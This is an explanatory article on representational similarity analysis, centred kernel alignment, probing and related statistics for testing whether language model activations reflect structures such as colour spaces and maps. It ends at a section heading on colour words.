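# Testing language models for structured world knowledge with representational similarity analysis

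## How are a language model's activations compared with a known structure?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by the distances between the items each represents. Neuroscientists introduced it in 2008 to relate brain activity to computational models, and researchers later applied it to language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. They use it to test whether a model's internal states reflect the structure of some part of the world, such as whether the model has similar internal states for colours that look alike to people, or for cities that are close together on a map.

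The test requires a reference structure, a known arrangement outside the model with which researchers compare what they find inside it. For colours, they can use the CIELAB colour space, which gives each colour three coordinates so that distance approximates perceived difference. Cities can be arranged by their distances in kilometres, months by their order in a cycle where December is next to January, and relatives by the number of steps between them in a family tree.

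### One vector for each item

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new vectors from those of the previous layer, and each token's vector comes to depend on the tokens around it. An activation is the vector the model computes for a piece of text at a given layer. The base version of BERT, a 2018 Google model used in much of the early research, has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers.

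Comparing a model's activations with a map requires one vector per city, but the model produces many. The name "Buenos Aires" is at least two tokens, each with a different activation at every layer, and these activations change with the surrounding sentence. The researcher therefore has to choose which layer to use, how to combine the tokens' activations, and what text to put around the name.

Researchers usually merge activations by averaging them. In *Higher-order Comparisons of Sentence Encoder Representations*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2019) averaged the activations of all the words in a sentence, a common step called mean-pooling. In part of *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, Chrupała and Alishahi (2019) used small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time, and took the network's state after the last symbol. For a single word,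 researchers can also average its activations across several sentences to reduce the influence of any one sentence.

A model's activations depend a good deal on the layer and the context, so a finding about "BERT" applies to one layer of BERT, given text in one particular way. *Blackbox meets blackbox* (Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues, 2019) used RSA to compare the first and last layers of the same model. Their similarity was about 0.75 and 0.80 in two recurrent models, ELMo and GoogleLM, but only about 0.35 in BERT, partly because BERT has more layers between its first and its last. The paper also varied how much preceding text each model received. Activations in the first layers of the recurrent models stopped changing once the context exceeded about three sentences, while BERT's activations kept changing with every sentence added.

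### Second-order isomorphism

Suppose a researcher has one activation for each of thirty colour words. The activation for "red" has 768 numbers, while CIELAB describes the colour with three, and nobody knows which of the 768, if any, correspond to which of the three. The activation also has no colour of its own to compare with red, so it is not obvious in what sense the two could match.

Representational similarity analysis rests on an idea from Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman's *Second-order isomorphism of internal representations* (1970). An isomorphism is a one-to-one correspondence that preserves structure. A first-order isomorphism would hold between an object and its representation, so the representation of a square would have to be something like a square. Shepard and Chipman required only that the representation of a square be closer to that of a rectangle than to that of a green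 flash or the taste of a persimmon. They called this correspondence second-order because it holds between two sets of relations, those among the objects and those among their representations.

This standard is permissive. A model's map of Europe could be upside down, mirrored, shrunk to a tenth of its size and rotated through hundreds of dimensions, and it would still pass perfectly, because the ranking of city pairs by distance would be unchanged. The standard does rule out a layout that places Lisbon nearer to Warsaw than to Madrid.

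### From brains to language models

Neuroscientists needed such a standard because no list pairs the voxels (small blocks of tissue) recorded by a brain scanner with the artificial units of a computational model. The same problem arises when comparing two people's brains, or a person's brain with a monkey's. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed comparing tables of the distances among activity patterns instead of the patterns themselves. They demonstrated this on scans of people looking at pictures of objects, relating two visual regions of the brain to computational models of widely varying complexity.

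Work with humans and monkeys then made the method widely known. Researchers showed both species images of animate and inanimate things, recorded activity in the inferior temporal cortex, and compared the resulting tables. They could do this even though the human data came from a scanner and the monkey data from single neurons. The review *Representational maps in the brain* treats this as the influential case for the method's versatility. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) describe the human table as having two large clusters, animate and inanimate, with faces forming a smaller cluster among the animate things.

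Abnar and colleagues credit Laakso and Cottrell with bringing the method to artificial networks in 2000, before it was called RSA. Abdou and colleagues list two forerunners in research on language: a 2017 analysis that related encodings of speech, text and images, and a 2018 study of artificial agents playing a language game. In 2019, several groups applied the method to pretrained language models.

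Two of those studies compared models with people. Abnar and colleagues used brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. The recurrent models came closest to the brain data, but all the models had low similarity to it, compared with an average of about 0.55 between one reader's brain data and another's. Abdou and colleagues used eye-tracking data from ten people who read 2,368 newspaper sentences. For each sentence, they measured how closely its similarities to the other sentences matched between two layers of BERT. For layers 11 and 12, this measure had a correlation of −0.88 with the time readers' eyes rested on the sentence, so the layers differed more on sentences that readers looked at for longer. Grammatical complexity may explain much of this correlation, since a standard measure of it had a correlation of 0.66 with the same reading times.

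Results of this type are hard to interpret because nobody fully understands either of the things being compared. Abnar and colleagues concede that a correlation between "two black boxes" is not enough. Chrupała and Alishahi replaced one of the boxes with a known structure. They invented a small language of bracketed sums in which only the last digit of each result is kept. In ((6+2)−(3+7)), the left bracket comes to 8, the right bracket to 0, and the whole to 8. One can then compute the exact distance between any two expressions as the difference between their values, the difference in depth between their syntax trees, or 1 minus the normalised count of fragments the trees share.

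They trained small networks to predict the expression's value, predict its depth, or rewrite it with its operators in front, and used these networks to check that RSA works as expected when the answer is known. They also scored networks with random weights, since an untrained network can produce orderly activations too. They then turned to English sentences and their syntax trees. BERT and InferSent, another sentence encoder, both matched the trees better than random networks or plain word counts did, and BERT's match was strongest in its intermediate layers.

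### Computing the score

RSA builds two dissimilarity matrices for the same list of items, one from the model's activations and one from the reference structure. Each matrix has one row and one column per item, and each cell holds the distance between two items. The distance from A to B is the same as from B to A, and each item's distance from itself is zero, so the cells above the diagonal, called the upper triangle, hold all the information. With n items, there are n(n − 1)/2 of these cells, which is 435 for thirty items and about 2.8 million for the sentences that Abdou and colleagues used. The researcher lists the values in both upper triangles in the same order of pairs. The correlation between the two lists is the similarity score.

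*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of representational similarity measures, describes RSA as a general method that leaves open which function compares items within a space and which compares the two spaces. Researchers make different choices. The distance between activations is usually measured with Euclidean distance, cosine distance (which depends only on the angle between two vectors) or correlation distance (1 minus the correlation between the two vectors' values). Chrupała and Alishahi give Pearson's correlation as their example of a function for comparing the two spaces, and Abnar and colleagues also use it. It measures how closely the paired values from the two spaces follow a straight line.

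Nili and colleagues advise against assuming a linear relationship in most cases. There is seldom a reason to expect that a distance twice as large in the reference structure is also twice as large, up to a constant, in the activations. They prefer rank correlation, which compares only the order in which the two lists of distances place the pairs.

Let the items A, B, C and D lie at 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line. Their distances are the reference structure, and the model has distances of its own:

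| Pair | Reference distance | Rank | Model distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| AC | 3 | 3 | 0.30 | 3 |
| AD | 7 | 6 | 0.50 | 5 |
| BC | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 2 |
| BD | 6 | 5 | 0.60 | 6 |
| CD | 4 | 4 | 0.40 | 4 |

The two rankings agree except at the top, where A and D are the farthest apart on the line but B and D are the farthest apart in the model.

Spearman's rho is Pearson's correlation computed on the ranks. When no two distances are equal it has a short formula, in which d is the difference between the two ranks of a pair and m is the number of pairs:

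ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

Here d is 1 for AD, −1 for BD and 0 for the other pairs, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/210 ≈ 0.94.

Kendall's tau compares the six distances two at a time, which gives 15 comparisons. A comparison is concordant if the same distance is larger in both lists and discordant if the order is reversed. The version called tau-a is the number of concordant comparisons minus the number of discordant ones, divided by the total number of comparisons. Only the comparison of AD with BD is discordant, so τ = (14 − 1)/15 = 0.87. The two coefficients describe the same single swap, so the lower number does not mean a worse model. Both range from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one.

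Neither would change if all the model distances were squared, because squaring positive numbers preserves their order. Pearson's coefficient on the raw distances would fall from 0.94 to 0.91.

Tau-a is useful when the reference structure contains many equal distances, as trees and categories do. Suppose a theory holds only that A and B belong to one category and C and D to another. It predicts one distance for AB and CD and a single larger distance for the other four pairs. Seven of the 15 comparisons between distances are then ties, which tau-a counts as neither concordant nor discordant but keeps in the denominator. Even if the model's distances fitted the theory perfectly, tau-a could not exceed 8/15, or 0.53, whereas Spearman's rho could reach 0.83. Because a theory that predicts only categories specifies less about the distances, Nili and colleagues recommend tau-a for comparing such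 a theory with a more detailed one. Tau-a takes much longer to compute than rho.

A score of 0.94 from four items still has to be compared with what chance would produce. The standard significance tests for correlations do not apply because the six distances are not independent, since moving A alone changes three of them. Researchers instead use a permutation test, in which they shuffle the item labels many times and recompute the score each time to see what scores arise by chance.

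### Centred kernel alignment

Some studies on language models report a different similarity score, centred kernel alignment (CKA). Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed it in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) for comparing layers within and between neural networks. CKA starts from similarities, whereas RSA usually starts from distances.

Let X be a table with one row of activation values for each of n items, and Y a table with the items' coordinates in the reference structure. The matrix K = XXᵀ holds the dot product of every pair of activations, and L = YYᵀ does the same for the reference coordinates. A dot product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results, so it is large when both point the same way. The centring matrix H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, in which I is the identity matrix and 1 a column of n ones, has the effect of subtracting the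 average item: after multiplication by H on both sides, every row and column of K sums to zero. With tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal, the score is

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

HSIC stands for Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, an older statistic for testing whether two sets of variables are related. Dividing by the square root removes the influence of overall size. The result lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 when the two centred matrices are proportional. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) interprets CKA geometrically as a measure of the angle between the two matrices. CKA is the cosine of that angle. If both spaces have only one coordinate, like the line in the example above, the formula reduces to the square of Pearson's correlation between the two lists of positions. Other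 kernels (measures of similarity between items) can replace the dot product, but Kornblith and colleagues found that one popular alternative gave similar results in most of their experiments.

Rotating or reflecting a space, reordering its coordinates, or scaling it uniformly leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching it in only one direction changes the score. Older methods such as canonical correlation analysis ignore every invertible linear change, including uneven stretching. Kornblith and colleagues deliberately avoided this property because they proved that any score with it gives the same result for all representations that have at least as many independent dimensions as there are items. Language model activations usually meet this condition. With thirty colour words and 768 numbers per activation, such a score would be the same for a perfect colour space and for thirty random vectors.

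CKA and RSA look like rivals, and different research communities use them, but the gap between them is small. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that they largely coincide once RSA includes a centring step. The reason takes three lines. The squared Euclidean distance between items i and j is

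D_ij = K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij

The first term is constant along row i and the second is constant along column j, so centring removes both and leaves HDH = −2HKH. The factor −2 appears in both spaces and cancels in the cosine between the two centred matrices. CKA with dot products therefore equals RSA on squared Euclidean distances if the researcher centres the distance matrices before comparing them by cosine.

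Without these provisos, the two measures can give very different scores. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, points out that three items can have a CKA of zero and still score about one third on uncentred RSA. This happens, for example, when one space puts the first two items at 0 and the third at 1, and the other puts the three items at −1, 1 and 0. The squared distances, in the order first–second, first–third, second–third, are 0, 1, 1 in one space and 4, 1, 1 in the other. Their cosine is 1/3 and the CKA is 0. Pearson's correlation between the same two triples is −1, because it subtracts a single overall mean, whereas centring subtracts the means of rows and columns. The equivalence also does not extend to the rank correlations that many RSA studies use, which Williams sets aside as hard to analyse. A CKA of 0.6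 in one paper therefore does not indicate the same degree of match as a Spearman's rho of 0.6 in another.

### Probes and control tasks

RSA and CKA compare how items are arranged, whereas a probe tests whether a known property can be predicted from activations. A probe is a small model, often a linear one, that researchers train on some items and test on others. It might, for example, predict a city's longitude from the activation of its name. Probes and RSA can give different results. Chrupała and Alishahi note that a probe may recover sentence length almost perfectly from an encoding whose RSA score with sentence length is low, because length is one of many things that affect the distances between encodings. Abdou and colleagues observe that probe accuracy has a ceiling. A probe that separates A from B and C from D without error does not show whether the two pairs are equally far apart.

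A probe is trained, so it can succeed by learning the task itself, even when the activations do not encode the structure being tested. If the training data always label the word "walk" a verb, for example, the probe may memorise that pairing. To check for this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) trains the same probe on a control task, which has shuffled or random targets that the activations are not expected to encode. For word classes, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes assigning each word in the vocabulary a random class and relabelling the whole corpus to match, so that "walk" might count as an adjective wherever it occurs. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If selectivity is low, the probe may have exploited spurious features, as *Understanding AI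 from the Inside* (2026) notes. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments on word classes, linear probes were more selective than more flexible ones and about as accurate, which is a good argument for keeping probes simple.

Two papers criticise this control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects to this one. In real English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same class, so the best strategy is pure memorisation, and the control is an easier and stranger problem than the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found contradictory results. Its probe reached 74.48% on the random classes, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the same study had shown it to be the most selective. The paper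 attributes this to the assumption that activations cannot encode random labels. If an activation identifies a word, a probe can use it to look up that word's random label.

A control probably works better when it targets the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a given activation into another run of the model would succeed. Activations from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the true labels among activations at the same position. Probes were scored by the probability of ranking a successful activation above a failed one, for which guessing gives 0.5. Against the second control,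 all 50 probes at the layers of main interest had positive selectivity, averaging 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone cannot explain their performance.

### Interventions

Even a selective probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give the example of a person deciding whether to eat an apple. One group of neurons responds to ripeness and drives the decision, and its activity spills over into a neighbouring area that plays no part in the decision. A decoder would find ripeness in both places. Observation alone cannot show which one drives the decision, because any correlation between a brain area and behaviour may come from a shared cause. They argue that use is a causal notion, and that the strongest evidence for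 it comes from changing the neural response directly while keeping the stimulus and the task the same. Their standard example is a 1990 experiment in which electrically stimulating monkey neurons that respond most strongly to a certain direction of motion biased the animals' reports towards that direction.

An intervention on a language model follows the same logic. The researcher changes an activation and checks whether the model's output changes as predicted. The researcher can copy in an activation from another text, which is called patching, or push the activation along a direction that a probe has found. This is far easier than in an animal, because software gives access to every activation and a run can start again from exactly the same state. The prediction must be specific, because almost any large disturbance alters the output somehow, and garbled text is not evidence of a map. For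 example, if a model uses a direction in its activations as longitude, pushing the activation of a city's name eastward along it should make the model place the city in a later time zone without changing its answers about the city's population.

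## What can raise or lower the score besides the structure being tested?

### Distances that share an item

Distances that share an item are not independent, so a permutation test shuffles the items and not the distances, as in *Local White Matter Architecture Defines Functional Brain Dynamics* (2018). The four items on a line in the previous section scored 0.94 from six distances. Treating those distances as independent would make the score look like strong evidence, with a p-value of 0.008, because only 6 of the 720 possible orders of six values agree so well.

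Nathan Mantel introduced this test in 1967 for detecting clusters of cancer cases in space and time. Each shuffle moves whole rows and columns of one matrix together, and the p-value is the share of scores at least as high as the real one. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, count the real labelling among the shuffles. If b of K shuffled scores reach the real score, then

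p = (1 + b) / (K + 1)

so 999 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 0.001.

A small number of items puts a hard limit on how low p can go. Four items have only 24 labellings, including the real one, so p cannot fall below 1/24, or about 0.04. In the example, swapping the labels A and B in the model's matrix also gives 0.94, so p is 2/24, or 0.08, ten times the naive figure. Symmetry raises the minimum. Four seasons in a circle keep the same distances under 8 of the 24 labellings (the rotations and reflections), so no model could get p below 8/24, or 1/3. With the twelve months the problem disappears, because only 24 of the 479 million labellings are equivalent.

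Shuffling also assumes that, without a real relationship, every labelling would be equally likely. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, show that the test can produce far too many false positives when this assumption is wrong. They simulated pairs of unrelated variables that each varied smoothly over a map. Nearby places then have similar values on both variables, so the two distance matrices have small entries in many of the same positions. Shuffling one variable destroys its smoothness, so the shuffled scores vary too little to serve as a baseline. With the smoothest variables, a test that should have given 5% false positives gave 25–40% with 50 places and up to 55% with 200.

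This is less of a worry when comparing activations with the map itself. Guillot and Rousset consider the simple test suitable when one side of the comparison is a fixed set of positions and the other varies in the same way everywhere. The problem matters if a researcher claims that a model arranges cities by climate or wealth, because both vary smoothly with location and the activations may too.

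A significant result also applies only to the items tested. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, use a bootstrap to estimate how much the score would change with other items. They draw items from the list with replacement, leave out the distances between an item and its own copy, and recompute the score. In their simulations, this method estimated the uncertainty accurately with about 40 items or more and overestimated it with fewer. When they treated only the people as a sample, and not the items, the false positive rate reached 60% with 40 simulated people. Averaging over many prompts or models while using the same thirty colour words probably carries a similar risk.

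### A few dominant dimensions

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, so one very large dimension can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found this in all four transformers they tested (the type of network behind BERT and most later language models). In the last layer of XLNet, one dimension averages 180, while the other 767 average about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. If two words both had a value of 180 in that dimension, their cosine similarity would be about 0.97 even if their activations were opposite in every other dimension.

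A dimension with a large constant value does little harm to RSA, because it raises all similarities and hardly changes which pairs are closest. A dimension with high variance is more serious, because it decides the ranking. Timkey and van Schijndel removed one dimension from layer 11 of BERT and compared the cosine similarities before and after. The remaining 767 dimensions explained less than 5% of the variance in the original similarities. When they removed three dimensions from the last layer of GPT-2, the rest explained 23%. In Word2Vec, which gives each word one fixed vector, the rest still explained over 99% after they removed the top dimension. A few dimensions also dominated Euclidean distance.

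These dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in first position had a mean similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. A researcher who entered some city names alone and others mid-sentence could therefore find two clear clusters that reflect position rather than geography.

The usual remedy is to standardise each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every dimension has the same variance. It is better to estimate the mean and standard deviation from a large sample of text than from the thirty items under test. Timkey and van Schijndel checked the effect of standardising against human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. It improved the match in every layer except BERT's early ones. Ranking the values within each activation helped in all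 layers, but often less than standardising did. Removing the top principal components (the directions of greatest variance) failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Subtracting only the mean, as CKA's centring does, was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because it leaves the variance unchanged.

After standardising, the late layers of these models matched the human ratings about as well as the middle layers did. This changed the conclusion of earlier studies, which had reported that the last layers lose information about word meaning.

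Newer models have the same problem in varying degrees. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) recorded activation values around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while those of Llama-3-8B never exceeded about 40. In middle layers with such extreme values, one or two components account for 50–90% of the variance, but it takes hundreds where values grow gradually. Models also differ in how similar their activations are on average. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), activations from different prompts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models but 0.8 in a Pythia model, so a raw similarity of 0.6 would be above average in the Llama and Mistral models but below average in the Pythia model.

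Findings differ on whether the dominant dimensions affect a model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel removed them from GPT-2 and XLNet with almost no effect on predictions. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, found between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions in the last layer of each of eight newer models. Setting them to zero lowered the accuracy of next-token prediction from 49.9% to 32.2% in a Qwen model and from 43.0% to 34.3% in a Pythia model, though it barely affected two others. In most of the models, these dimensions raise the probability of common tokens such as "the". That is useful for prediction, but a test for a colour space or a map should not measure word frequency, so it is reasonable to reduce the weight of these dimensions.

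### Too few items for the number of dimensions

CKA, as defined in the previous section, gives unrelated data a positive score, and the score grows with the number of dimensions per item. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so their similarity matrix has large values on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere. Any two such matrices are nearly proportional, so their CKA is close to 1.

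Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for the score of two random tables with n items and with p and q dimensions:

CKA ≈ pq / √((p² + (n + 1)p)(q² + (n + 1)q))

For activations of 768 numbers, it gives these chance levels:

| Items | Against a reference with 3 coordinates | Against other activations of 768 numbers |
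|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| 3,000 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

So a CKA of 0.3 between a model's representations of thirty colour words and their CIELAB coordinates could be pure noise. The formula assumes independent dimensions, but the dimensions of real activations are not independent, so shuffling gives a better estimate of the score expected by chance for a given dataset.

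Murphy and colleagues found this problem in real data. They compared image-recognition networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same images, then shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the images. Shuffling lowered ordinary CKA only slightly for brain scans and not at all for magnetic recordings. The same problem occurs with language models. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding noise to the activations or shuffling the items raised ordinary CKA.

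Debiased CKA removes most of this bias by leaving out the diagonal and averaging only over combinations of different items. It ranges from −1 to 1. Murphy and colleagues found that it stayed at zero for random and shuffled data, was still slightly positive for the brain scans, and showed no match for the magnetic recordings. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) points out that a bias remains when researchers record only some of a system's neurons. This matters more for brains than for language models, where every dimension is available.

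Comparing scores without debiasing requires the same number of items on both sides, which researchers can get by drawing random subsets of the larger set. Matching the number of items does not correct for a difference in dimensions, such as 768 in one model and 4,096 in the other. Gröger and colleagues instead rescale each score against its own baseline of shuffled scores. If τ is the value that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, a score s becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.60 with τ = 0.35 becomes 0.38.

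RSA based on correlation avoids this bias. It leaves out the diagonal and subtracts the mean distance, so its average over all labellings is exactly zero. CKA has another weakness that debiasing does not address. Murphy and colleagues cite work by Davari and others, who moved a subset of the items together through the space and so could raise or lower CKA without changing what the network does.

### Groups that carry the whole score

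Suppose items A to F lie at 0, 1, 3, 10, 11 and 13 on a line, so that A, B and C form one group and D, E and F another. A model that represents only the groups gives one small distance to the six pairs within a group and one large distance to the nine pairs across groups. These distances contain no information about the order of the items, yet their correlation with the distances on the line is 0.86 by Spearman's rho and 0.94 by Pearson's correlation.

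A model can even reverse the order of the distances within every group and still get a rho of 0.76. In one example, the model's distances between groups are all 10, which is their average in the reference. Within the first group, the reference distances are 1 for AB, 3 for AC and 2 for BC, while the model's are 3, 1 and 2. The second group is reversed in the same way.

A model can score high just by separating items into broad groups, and a permutation test doesn't rule this out because the relationship it detects is real. With ten items in each of two well-separated groups, only one labelling in 92,378 keeps the groups intact, so a model that represents only the split would get a p-value of about 0.00001. Many reference structures contain such a split, such as continents for cities, warm and cool for colours, and generations for relatives. A high score for a world map, for example, may only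 mean that the model separates European cities from Asian ones.

The most direct check is to compute the score within each group, which in the example lowers it from 0.76 to −1. To get a p-value, the researcher shuffles labels only within groups, so that every shuffle preserves the split. Gröger and colleagues also say that clustered items require this kind of restricted permutation. The drawback is that each group has fewer items than the full set, and three per group allow only 36 labellings.

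Partial correlation uses all the pairs at once. The researcher makes a third matrix z with 0 for pairs in the same group and 1 for pairs across groups, and removes from both the model's distances x and the reference distances y whatever z predicts:

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

For the backwards model, r_xy is 0.76, r_xz is 0.96 and r_yz is 0.86, which give a partial correlation of −0.46. Partial correlation works well when the third matrix is a simple split into groups, but it is less reliable when that matrix holds something that varies smoothly, such as geographic distance. A linear correction removes only part of the shared structure, and in Guillot and Rousset's simulations the partial test had nearly as many false positives as the simple one. Even with the real positions and elevations of 196 sites in Cameroon, the partial test had a false positive rate of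 27.5% at a nominal 5% level.

In *Picking BERT's Brain*, Lepori and McCoy (2020) tested whether BERT's activation for the verb in a sentence like "The doctors by the cars are ugly" depends on the subject, "doctors". The verb in every sentence was "is" or "are", so the activations could be expected to split into two groups, one for each verb. A reference structure that joined static word vectors for the verb and its subject scored 0.524, while one that used the verb and a random noun from outside the sentence scored 0.440. Most of the first score therefore probably came from the verb. The part due to the subject is closer to the difference of 0.084, which was statistically significant.

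### Spelling, frequency and prompts

Averaging activations over tokens brings names that share a word closer together, such as "light blue" and "dark blue" or "New York" and "New Orleans", whatever the model has learned about colours or places. Researchers can easily test rival explanations of this type by building a distance matrix from spelling, for example from the share of tokens two names have in common, and using it in a partial correlation. They can also choose items that don't overlap. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) did so with its pairs of related concepts and of synonyms, which looked different in writing.

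Word frequency is harder to avoid. Timkey and van Schijndel cite earlier evidence that static word vectors encode how common a word is and that this biases cosine similarity. Macocco and colleagues mention a study of BERT in which the most extreme dimensions of the hidden layers were larger for more common input words. Capital cities are mentioned more often than small towns, and "red" more often than "mauve", so a frequency effect can look like a division between important and minor places or between basic and unusual colours. Researchers can control for frequency with a partial correlation, as they can for spelling, using a matrix of differences in log frequency.

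The text around the item also affects the score. If every prompt reads "The city of ... is located in", the shared words add a common component to the activations, which centring largely removes. If the wording differs between items, it adds distances that have nothing to do with the items. Applying several wordings to every item and averaging the activations reduces the influence of any one wording. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* found that averaging over all tokens gave a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for practically any two words, including random pairs. A single token near the start of the text dominated the average, and leaving out the first position fixed this.

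Averages over sentences contain noise, which makes distances too large. A word whose activations vary a lot between sentences will seem far from every other word. Schütt and colleagues recommend cross-validated distances for brain data, and the same calculation works for language models. The researcher splits the sentences in half, computes the difference vector between two items in each half, and takes the dot product of the two vectors. Noise that is independent between the halves cancels on average, so two identical items get a distance that varies around zero and can be negative.

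### Choosing the best layer

Most researchers do not know in advance which layer should contain the structure, so they compute the score at every layer and report the highest. If each of 12 independent layers has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 46%, and with 32 layers it is 81%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real figures are lower, but still above 5%. Trying several prompts, distance measures or tokens and reporting the best result raises the chance further.

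Gröger and colleagues solve this by repeating the search for the highest score inside the permutation test. They shuffle the items in the same way for all layers, so that the layers keep their resemblance to one another, then recompute every score and keep the maximum. They compare the real maximum with these shuffled maxima, each taken over the same number of scores. Correcting each layer separately and then taking the highest corrected score does not work. In their simulations with random data, such scores still rose with the number of layers. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) has since adopted the procedure.

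Model width and layer search can have a large effect on the result. Several studies had reported that language models and image models become more alike as they improve. Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis on 204 pairs of models with 1,024 captioned images. Before correction for width and layer search, CKA between the two types of model correlated at 0.86 with the language model's ability. After correction, the correlation fell to 0.45. With a measure of shared nearest neighbours instead of CKA, it stayed near 0.85. As the models improved, they became more similar in which items they placed close together, but there was little evidence that their overall layouts became more similar.

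A simpler option is to choose the layer using some of the items and compute the score on the rest. This leaves fewer items for the score, and distances between items in different sets go unused.

### Rival structures and the noise ceiling

A significant score shows that the activations and the reference have something in common. Schütt and colleagues warn against taking it as support for that particular reference, an error they call the "single-model-significance fallacy". Similar items tend to be similar in almost any representation, so many references will produce significant scores. A better test is whether the intended reference scores higher than plausible alternatives on the same items. For a map, the alternatives might be a split by continent, a split by language, shared spelling, and distances between static word vectors. Lepori and McCoy's random-noun reference is a good example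 because it contains everything in the tested reference except the part in question.

Variation in the data also limits how high a score any reference could achieve. Neuroscientists call this limit the noise ceiling. They usually estimate it by correlating each person's distance matrix with the average of the other people's for a lower bound, and with the average of everyone's for an upper bound. A language model gives the same activations each time for the same text, but different prompts can take the place of different people. If matrices from different prompts correlate at r, the best possible reference is the part they have in common, which correlates with each of them at about √r. A reference that scores 0.45 is therefore close to the ceiling of 0.5 when r = 0.25, but when r = 0.95 the ceiling is about 0.97, and the same score leaves most of the arrangement unexplained.

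It helps to run the analysis on data with a known answer before looking at any activations. The reference should score 1 against itself and about zero, on average, against a shuffled copy. If the shuffled copy's average is not close to zero, the method has a bias like CKA's. Murphy and colleagues recommend both shuffled and random data as controls. Shuffling keeps the internal structure of the data and breaks only the link between the two sides, while random data show the effect of the number of dimensions alone. These checks also catch mistakes such as two lists of items in different orders.

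### When a null result counts

A low score may mean that the model lacks the structure or that the test failed to detect it. Permutation tests on distance matrices are not very sensitive. *Adaptive Mantel Test for Association Testing in Imaging Genetics Data* (2017) describes the classical Mantel test, which is one of these, as having extremely low power even in moderately high dimensions. The review *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence* (2013) cites simulations in which other tests of association detected relationships more often. With ten items and several thousand activation values per item, a non-significant result is very weak evidence that the model lacks the structure.

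Adding items is the easiest improvement. Forty is a reasonable minimum because Schütt and colleagues' bootstrap became accurate at that number, though it doesn't guarantee sensitivity. Some structures have fewer items than that, such as the twelve months. In those cases, the interval around the score is more informative than the p-value. If the estimate is 0.05, an interval from −0.02 to 0.12 rules out a strong match, while an interval from −0.4 to 0.5 rules out almost nothing.

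A researcher can measure the test's sensitivity by adding a known structure to the real activations. The researcher first shuffles the items to remove any existing match, then adds the reference coordinates along a few directions and increases their share of the variance until the test detects them in, say, 80% of runs. If that takes 2% of the variance, a null result on the real activations means that the structure probably takes up less than about 2%. If it takes 40%, a null result is nearly uninformative, because a model could hold a complete map in a small part of its activations while other features account for the rest.

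The choice of distance measure can also produce a null result. The correlation between two distance matrices can be zero even when the underlying variables are related. Distance correlation, which uses Euclidean distances and centres both matrices by row and column, is zero in theory only if the variables are independent. Rank correlation allows for curved relationships, and nearest-neighbour overlap can find agreement about close items when the large distances disagree, as it did for Gröger and colleagues. The overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n items, whatever the number of dimensions. If standardised activations show no match on any of these measures, and the same test can detect a planted structure of modest size, the null result is a finding about the model.

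## Are colour words arranged in language models as colours are in human perception?

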